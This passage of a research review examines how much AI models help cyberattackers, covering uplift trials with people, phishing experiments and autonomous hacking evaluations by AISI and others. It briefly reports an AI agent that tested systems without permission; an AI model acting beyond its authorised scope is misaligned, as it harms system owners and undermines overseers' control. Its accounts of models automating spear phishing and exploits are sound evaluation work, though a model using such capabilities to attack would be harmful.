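The limit should also be an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. Similarly, 5% more fraud costs much more than 5% more of some rare kind of sabotage.

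A fixed baseline, however, does not show how much a single release changes. Withholding the fifteenth model would lower the annual loss only from $2.08 billion to $1.98 billion, because the other fourteen would still be in use. The post-AI baseline is therefore the right one for estimating the effect of a single release, and the pre-AI baseline for deciding whether the total loss has become intolerable. A developer can attempt the first calculation alone, but the second needs someone who watches the whole industry. The second also gets harder every year because fewer attackers work without AI, so numerical estimates such as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* have to reconstruct conditions without AI.

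The choice of baseline matters most when the baseline is a competitor's product. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The argument for this comparison is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this holds only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They doubt all three conditions, especially the last, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

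Williams and colleagues offer the analogy of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts hold all the owners liable, which seems right. It is reasonable to include "someone else would have done it" in an estimate of marginal risk, but using it to set safeguards lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

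### What each step of an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the cost of an attack. They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, which track the cost of a basket of goods that people typically buy. They propose a basket of typical cyberattacks and ask which steps AI makes cheaper.

They chose seven kinds of attack for the basket, using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on earlier incidents. The seven include phishing, malware, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and attacks on unknown flaws. They favoured kinds that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each attack, devised tests of whether a model could do the work at those points, and planned to combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces costs.

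To check where the bottlenecks were, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days of work each stage would take a median-skilled Google expert without AI, along with expenses such as hardware. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. The averages were:

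| Stage | Share of the total | Cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |
| Command and control (directing the planted code) | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
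| Actions on objectives (the theft or damage itself) | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |

SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020, distorts the last row. Without it, the final stage averages 11% of the total and only $16,500.

With shares like these, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would reduce the cost of the average attack by 18%, while one that eliminated the cost of installation would reduce it by about 3%. Defenders can use the same figures to decide where to look first.

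Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished hacking challenges. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). Many failures came from small errors in commands or from trying minor variations of an approach that wasn't working. The researchers judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI at the time mainly offered speed and scale. Models have since improved so much that the scores are only of historical interest.

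The method has held up better, though it is unfinished. The published results are mostly success rates, with a chart of where costs might fall, so readers can't tell how much cheaper any attack has become. The estimates of human costs also come from well-paid professionals who imagined how they would repeat some of the most famous attacks in history. An ordinary ransomware gang has different wages and bottlenecks, and may pay outsiders for the stages it finds hard.

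Another problem with price indexes is that people change what they buy when prices change. Attackers similarly switch methods when one becomes harder. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 as automated filters improved, while voice phishing, in which the criminal talks to the victim, rose to 11%. A basket of attacks chosen a few years ago would now give too much weight to email phishing. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and intend the basket to change as they do.

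### How much cybercrime there already is

An estimate of marginal risk also needs a figure for current harm. The most widely quoted one comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows 49,711 for 2001, so most of the growth came well before language models were useful to criminals. Reported losses in 2025 were almost $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026).

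About 85% of that money has little to do with breaking into computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026) puts losses from cyber-enabled fraud at $17.7 billion. IC3 attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. It attributes $435 million to data breaches. A model that only improved hacking would therefore directly affect a small part of the FBI's total, while one that only improved persuasion could affect most of it.

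The total also leaves out a great deal. Many victims never report the crime, though nobody knows how many, and those who do often count only part of the damage. Security Point Break (2026) gives the FBI's figures for ransomware as more than 3,600 complaints and $32.3 million in losses, or less than $9,000 per complaint. That is far too low for an attack that can stop a company from working. The FBI says the figure is often too low because many victims leave out lost business, downtime and repairs.

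The standard source on how attackers get in is the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) from the telecoms company Verizon. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches and 31,000 security incidents, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. For the first time in the DBIR's 19 years, exploits were more common than stolen credentials. Mandiant's figure for exploits in 2025 is 32%.

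Verizon's researchers attribute the jump from 20% to 31% more to organisations falling behind with updates than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though they expect new models to make matters worse. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Both datasets are also old for this field. Verizon's runs from November 2024 to October 2025, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, so it ends before the jumps that AISI saw in April 2026. Both datasets cover only breaches that somebody discovered, and Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, so they miss the small firms that never call in an investigator.

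A model's ability to write better phishing emails can also look unimportant when measured by share of breaches but important when measured by share of losses. Only 6% of Mandiant's intrusions began with email phishing, but business email compromise, for which the same skill is useful, cost the FBI's complainants $3 billion, nearly seven times as much as data breaches.

The last of these figures is the time attackers take to exploit a flaw. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the software's maker released a fix. A few very early attacks can produce such a mean. If attackers exploit one flaw 40 days before the fix and two others nine and ten days after it, the mean is minus seven, even though the fix came first in two of the three cases. The calculation also excludes flaws that nobody exploits, so the figure doesn't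 show how quickly a typical flaw becomes dangerous.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they may gain more from them because they have the source code, their network logs and the authority to change things. Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysing those logs at machine speed favours defenders, whether the model is open or closed. A software maker can also look for flaws before selling the product. If the most capable models are closed at first, the maker may have a few months to search before attackers can download something comparable.

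Attackers need only one flaw and, unlike defenders, don't have to keep anything running. If a model writes a faulty exploit, the attacker has to try again, but a faulty fix may shut down a hospital's booking system. Owners therefore have good reason to test a fix before they install it, and getting better at finding flaws won't shorten that testing.

Verizon's previous edition put the median time to install a fix at 32 days, and Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) reports that it has since increased. Suppose an owner takes 32 days to install a fix, and an attacker needs 20 days after its release to work out how to exploit the flaw. The attacker then has 12 days to use the exploit. If a model cuts the 20 days to two, the attacker has 30 days, even though no one has found a new flaw. The owner would have to install the fix within 14 days to bring that back down to 12.

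Many owners of vulnerable systems never finish fixing them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, and the organisations in Verizon's data had fully dealt with only 26% of them, according to Positive Technologies. Tenable reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities organisations had to fix rose significantly in a year. When models help software makers find more flaws, they issue more fixes, and the same overstretched staff have to install them. Every published fix also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was.

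The evidence on detection is mixed. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first signs of an intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. But the median time an intruder went unnoticed also rose, from 11 days to 14, and Kutscher thinks attackers had become better at evading defences. Spies increasingly hide in routers and similar devices that don't run ordinary security software, and there the defender's better access to the system helps much less.

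On these figures, defenders are likely to gain most where the software's maker finds the flaws and updates install automatically, as they do on most phones. Attackers are likely to gain most against old servers, specialised equipment and organisations with nobody to maintain their systems. Fraud is different because it works by deceiving the customer, which a software update can't fix, though a bank can delay a suspicious payment.

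## Experiments with human participants

Controlled experiments measure uplift most directly because they compare what people achieve with and without a model. Someone who has already attempted a break-in would bring that experience to a second attempt, so researchers compare separate groups, or one person's results on two similar tasks.

### What a sound trial needs

Participants should be randomly assigned to work with or without the model. People who already use AI for security work may be more motivated or more skilled than people who don't, so comparing those two groups could overstate the model's effect.

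Random assignment can still put most of the talented people in one group, especially in a small trial. Some researchers reduce this risk by pairing people with similar experience and then deciding at random which of the two gets the model. Others have each person do one task with the model and one without. This keeps differences between people from skewing the comparison, but what people learn on the first task may help them on the second, so researchers have to vary the order.

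The control group should have what a real attacker would have without the model, which usually means at least a search engine and the standard free tools.

Trials also need enough people. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task unaided and 28% can with a model. A trial would need about 75 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With 20 in each group, the result would usually not be significant, even though the model had nearly tripled the success rate.

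The tasks should resemble an attacker's work. Most trials use capture-the-flag challenges because success is easy to check, but participants know that a way in exists. Real intruders have to decide which systems to examine and when to give up, often while defenders are trying to stop them.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing a measure of success after seeing the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial whose organisers registered the design before participants started work, and the statistical analysis before they learned which group each participant had been in.

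### Early trials of hacking and phishing

In 2024, Meta ran a trial of its Llama 3 405B model with 62 of its own employees, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Half the volunteers had experience of attacking systems, and the other half were technical staff without it. Each person spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with both the search engine and the model. Reviewers credited participants with completing up to four phases, from finding what was running on the machine to gaining full control of it.

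The 31 novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, out of a possible 124 each time. Experts completed 6% fewer with the model. If the model made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur 34% of the time for novices and 75% for experts. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

Everyone worked without the model first, so participants may have learned things in the first hour that helped in the second, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. In the second hour, some participants were running late for meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that observers would have a complete record, which would make it look less helpful. Wan and colleagues list these problems themselves and accept that the trial could detect only large effects. The trial is decent evidence that a 2024 chatbot didn't greatly improve what people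 could hack in an hour, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit to novices.

Phishing is easier to study because the victim's response is the outcome. OpenAI's testers had called GPT-4's phishing emails realistic without reporting that they sent any. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked a link. They assigned each recipient at random to one of four kinds of email:

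| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

The spam email is a weak control, since few serious attackers would use one. The comparison with human experts is more useful, but the experts wrote one message for everyone in their group, while the AI system tailored each message to its recipient. Experts who had also tailored their messages might have got more clicks. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, and the experts could have been considerably better or worse than the AI.

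The evidence that the system saves time is stronger. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target when they did the work by hand for four targets, and less than three minutes with the AI system and a person checking. At those speeds, someone working an eight-hour day could write to 14 people by hand or nearly 180 with the system. Four targets is a tiny sample, but the gap is so wide that a better measurement would be unlikely to close it.

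Heiding and colleagues randomised the recipients of phishing emails rather than the attackers, so their experiment measured how good the emails were but not how much a particular criminal would improve by using a model. The recipients, mostly students and other people around universities, had signed up for what they thought was targeted marketing, so they may have been more likely than most people to click. A click is also only the first step in a successful fraud. The researchers also tested models as filters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones, but 18 is too few to show how often it would block legitimate mail.

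### A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research institute, to run a larger trial of hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, from novices to people with technical backgrounds. The researchers gave half of them access to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three chains of challenges covering networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

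Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so completion rates there can't show whether the model was useless or helped people get most of the way. Confirming even an 18-point gain could take about 150 novices, as in the example above, and RAND had only 157 participants across all skill levels. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a substantial benefit to novices on easy targets.

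Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the model gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. If they are right, these models might affect crime mainly by leading more people to try hacking, even if most of them remain poor at it.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If a model helps some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, it can raise the average finishing time.

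Half the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is the right test of a commercial chatbot as sold. Someone using an open-weight model without safeguards would lose less time to refusals, but the model would be somewhat older.

### Penetration testers with an agent

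A trial published in November 2026 found much larger effects. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a client pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to AI. Those participants had an agent, powered by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that could run commands itself. The others could not use any language model.

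Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network. Only its outer part was reachable from outside, and participants had permission to test only some of the systems. Experts checked each weakness a participant reported and gave it between one and eight points for severity. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

| | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone, one run |
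|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Mean number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems without permission | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher and had more findings, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. About 65% of the people with AI reached the internal network, compared with 15% of those without. This result matters most for judging attacks, because valuable systems are usually on that network.

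The gain was very uneven. A participant working without AI got the best score, and the unaided group found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them serious. People with the same model also tended to take the same route, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network got in at the same point. A defender who runs that model may well find many of the same openings before an attacker does.

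The AI-assisted group also made more false claims. The experts rejected about a quarter of its findings, compared with roughly 19% of the other group's. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 incidents of unauthorised testing, but such testing remained more common with AI when Yu and colleagues left those four pairs out. Criminals work without permission anyway, but an agent that enters systems they didn't choose also makes them easier to notice.

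This is strong evidence that an agent helped these people with this network, but the experiment involved only one model and one target. The control condition, in which participants worked without these tools, is also already a little artificial. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China, and 95% had used language models for that work in the previous year. Taking the tools away may have hurt some participants' performance more than it would have a few years earlier, when they were used to working alone.

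### Whether novices or experts gain more

Novices benefit most clearly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws, and defenders do it to understand malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with a model available for one program chosen at random. The model raised novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, but it helped the experts little.

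*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which uses the same data as a baseline for judging AI agents, explains that this rate is a participant's score for understanding the program divided by the time taken. A 98% rise could mean understanding the same amount in half the time, or nearly twice as much in the same time. Part of the gain was speed, since participants dealt with well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast. The model also misled some of the experts, notably by pointing to nonexistent vulnerabilities. Basque and colleagues found most of their participants through personal and professional contacts, restricted the tools they could use, and relied on participants' own reports of their expertise.

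Meta's and RAND's results both suggest that novices benefit more from a model than experts do, though neither difference is statistically significant. Novices have more to learn from a model's basic explanations, while experts may lose time checking bad advice.

Two reports on the same hacking competition appear to conflict on whether AI helps stronger or weaker teams more. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large productivity gains for experienced groups and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

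Much of a disagreement like this can come from the choice of measure. Going from one solved challenge to three is a larger proportional gain than going from 15 to 25 (a factor of 3 rather than 1.7) but a smaller absolute gain (two challenges rather than ten). The teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that had built an agent in time for the contest were probably keener than average, so neither account isolates the effect of the model. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), an August update on the company's tests, reports that AI-assisted teams were faster but the leading human team still solved more challenges.

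Skill with AI may matter as much as skill at hacking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 people, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest on a university campus. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift. Some participants who knew little about security but had used AI a lot scored competitively, while people with intermediate knowledge of security and little experience with AI solved few challenges.

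Under time pressure, many participants stopped working alongside the assistant and handed it whole tasks. More expert participants gave it useful technical detail, while less expert ones often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. But a few beginners used the assistant as a tutor and solved challenges they could not have approached without it.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) studied a single beginner in much more detail. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student who had worked in IT for about six years but had never hacked anything. She used an AI agent on challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the study compared her results with the recollections of 29 people who had tried them the year before. The agent gave her an overview of unfamiliar work and let her try many approaches quickly.

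This case study is useful as a description of how a beginner learns with an agent, but it had only one participant, who knew what the study was about. Schachner and Wachter sensibly chose not to run significance tests on it. Their comparison group of 29 people wasn't free of AI either, since only 31% said they had no experience of using it in their work.

### Success, speed and confidence

People can feel that a model is helping even when their results barely change. Novices in Meta's study reported less mental effort and faster learning with Llama 3, but their improvement could have been due to chance. But participants in Tang and colleagues' contest trusted the assistant less after a day of using it, and expected it to solve fewer challenges for them. They complained of faulty reasoning, invented facts and code that didn't work.

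A model might affect crime by raising novices' confidence without raising their skill. A novice who wrongly believes that a model makes hacking easy may attempt an attack and fail, which increases the number of attempts but lowers the share that succeed. A survey question about how helpful the model was can't distinguish this novice from one whose skills have improved.

Experiments have found gains in speed more reliably than gains in success, at least with models from before 2026. Heiding and colleagues used AI to cut the time needed for each email by more than 90%, but did not get significantly more clicks than the human experts. Basque and colleagues found that AI sped up the analysis of familiar code. In RAND's trial, both groups of finishers were faster with AI, but not significantly. The exception is the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which everyone had eight hours and the people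 with AI got much further.

### Whether newer models explain the disagreement

RAND found little uplift with chatbots from 2025, and Yu and colleagues found a great deal with an agent from 2026. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's participants had to pass commands and results between a chatbot and the target, while the agent in Yu and colleagues' trial could act by itself. Yu and colleagues chose a model that seldom refused authorised work, and they recruited people with some knowledge of penetration testing. They also gave credit for each weakness found, whereas RAND mainly measured whether a participant completed the whole chain.

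RAND came closer to isolating the change in technology by keeping the challenges the same. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier chatbots with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running as agents. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with almost no guidance and no security knowledge from the person running them. Months earlier, technical participants with eight hours and a chatbot had nearly always failed the harder challenges.

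That leap came from both newer models and the switch from chatbots to agents, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also had no new group of human participants. Still, it is good evidence that RAND's original result was already out of date when it appeared in May 2026.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a similar result from the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which 5.2% of novices with language models completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the transcripts in November 2026 and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so both null results may partly reflect the quality of models in mid-2025.

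But the age of the models can't explain all of the difference between studies. Basque and colleagues recruited their participants in 2024 and 2025, and their novices improved more clearly than RAND's, who used models at least as new. The difference is probably due to the task. Chatbots could already explain code well, and the novices in the Basque study needed little else. In an attack with many steps, one wrong command or misunderstood result can undo the benefit of many good explanations.

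### When the model can do the task alone

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that uplift studies with human participants are difficult to carry out well and can take months to plan and run. By the time researchers have recruited people, obtained ethical approval, built the tasks and checked the results by hand, the models have changed.

The person working with a model can also limit the result. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, an agent working alone would have come second in the contest, using about a fifth of the time and $96 of computing. Tang and colleagues found that poor instructions often held the human participants back more than the model's reasoning did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in biology. Novices with models beat experts on several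 tests, but the models often did better still without the novices. In cases like these, a human trial underestimates what a novice could achieve by letting the model work alone.

Yu's experiment suggests the opposite. The agent alone scored above the average for people with AI, but it kept working on a system that gave it no route to the internal network, which it never reached. Several participants told it to try something else and got into the network. One run isn't enough to conclude that the agent couldn't have done this alone, and two more capable models from OpenAI have since completed AISI's hardest simulated network unaided, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A person's judgement about where to look evidently still helps weaker or cheaper agents.

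Capture-the-flag contests are losing their use as a measure of human skill because AI can now solve many of the challenges. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) describe building an agent that solved twenty challenges from a beginners' contest in less than ten minutes, although the organisers had told them beforehand that language models weren't much help. At another event, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges. One of the other three required players to deceive the organisers in person. If researchers run a trial with easier challenges, nearly every participant with an agent will succeed, and the trial will mostly measure whether participants could install the agent.

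Human trials can still examine the parts of a crime that these puzzles omit, such as choosing a victim, staying unnoticed and turning access into money. But this is difficult with volunteers such as Meta's employees and Yu's participants, who had no criminal purpose. A few hours in a study is also very different from months of work by a gang that depends on the income, and researchers cannot ethically let participants attack real companies.

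Using simulated networks with human defenders would be a practical improvement. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which defenders can detect and respond to attacks, because existing tests measure only what the attacker gains from AI. Such trials would be considerably more expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. A trial could also give the defenders AI in some runs but not others, to show how much of the attackers' gain remains when both sides have the same help.

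## Tests of models working alone

Without human participants, testers can run a new model against the same targets as older models within days, repeat the test and compare the scores. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). By contrast, RAND's trial of people using 2025 chatbots did not appear until May 2026.

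These tests measure capability rather than uplift, because nobody attempts the same work without the model. The difference matters less as models become able to carry out whole attacks. The value of a model that can do half of an attack depends on whether the attacker can do the other half, but if a model can do all of it after being told the goal, anyone with unrestricted access can do at least that much. For a novice who could do none of it before, the uplift is nearly all of the model's capability, while an expert who could have done it anyway mostly saves time.

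### Separate tasks and whole attacks

The older kind of test gives a model one self-contained security problem at a time, usually a capture-the-flag challenge that a program can mark automatically. AISI's tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and cryptography. It grades each one by the experience a person would need to solve it. In mid-2026, AISI compared models on 70 of these tasks:

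| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about one to three years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years | 8 |

Someone has already isolated the problem in an expert-level task and made sure that it has a solution, so solving it does not make a model the equal of an expert. The top level has only eight tasks, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points of that level's score.

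A cyber range tests the planning that separate tasks leave out. The model has to find its way through a simulated network, link many steps together and recover when something fails. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single failure ended the attempt, the model would complete 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would complete 72%. Reliability at each step matters less than this in practice because models can go back and try again, but a modest improvement in it can still look like a sudden, large improvement in range results.

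Ranges are expensive to build, so few exist. AISI had only two in spring 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and it used its larger collection of separate tasks to estimate trends.

With either kind of test, the score depends on the setup as well as the model. The model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results. It also has a budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that two weeks of work on the scaffold raised one leading model's success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, since a patient attacker might set the model up better than the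 testers did.

### The 87% claim and other early results

*LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, University of Illinois, April 2024) reported that an agent built by connecting GPT-4 to an automation framework could exploit 87% of a set of one-day vulnerabilities. These are flaws that have become public but that some owners haven't yet fixed.

A GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 security flaws when it had the published description of each one. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. The test therefore mostly measured whether GPT-4 could turn a description into a working attack, not whether it could break into a system it knew nothing about.

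That is still useful to an attacker, because descriptions of flaws are public and many owners are slow to install updates. But critics, including the security researcher Chris Rohlf, pointed out that people had already published exploits for many of these flaws and that the agent could search the web. The agent may have found and adapted existing code rather than working out an attack itself. Fang and colleagues withheld the agent's instructions at OpenAI's request, which was a reasonable precaution but made it hard for outsiders to settle this question or check the headline figure.

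The paper's baseline was weak too. Two free security tools exploited none of the 15 flaws, but neither can read a written description, so they had less information than the agent. A better comparison would have been a person with the same descriptions and a search engine. Even without these problems, 13 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 60% to 98% on similar flaws.

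Other early results were much weaker. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. One of AISI's first ranges had nine hidden pieces of text for a model to collect in turn, and AISI published results for the first three. Models increasingly got the first but seldom got the second or third, even when AISI tested each stage separately.

### From apprentice to expert tasks

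By autumn 2025, the best models completed half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks on average. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of this increase may come from larger token budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the practitioner and expert tasks, compared with 2.5 million for the easier ones. Allowing more tokens is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

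Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it can no longer show which model is better or how fast models are improving. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reported that this was happening across the field by July 2026. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

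The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included solutions to the older ones. Both scores could matter to an attacker. Many servers still have old flaws, and a memorized solution works against those. The lower score better indicates how the model would do against servers whose owners install updates promptly.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the longest task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the estimate was 16 minutes.

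In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* called the figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 under the earlier estimate.

The choice of dates may explain part of the revision. The chart behind the eight-month figure in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up then, leaving out the slower years would shorten the estimated doubling time even without new results.

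Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would take almost two years to progress from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and, on the same token budget, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest hacking model of its day, but the jump is still too large for the trend to explain.

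These results are also close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and AISI had only a few human timings for the six longest. GPT-5.5 always solved five of those six, and it always solved the other one when AISI removed the token limit. AISI kept the limit when calculating its trend because without it, models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The published task lengths are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

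Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results for software engineering from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task models can complete, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. Its estimate for the period since 2019 was 9.8 months.

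The agreement gives some confidence in the rough speed, but less in what the numbers mean. The studies all used much the same method, so they share its weaknesses. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for a model, and some that take people a long time are easy for it. A task that takes an expert eight hours may consist mostly of reading, which a model does in minutes. AISI cautions that the curve isn't a forecast, and the curve also doesn't show how models would do against defended systems.

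### The first completed range

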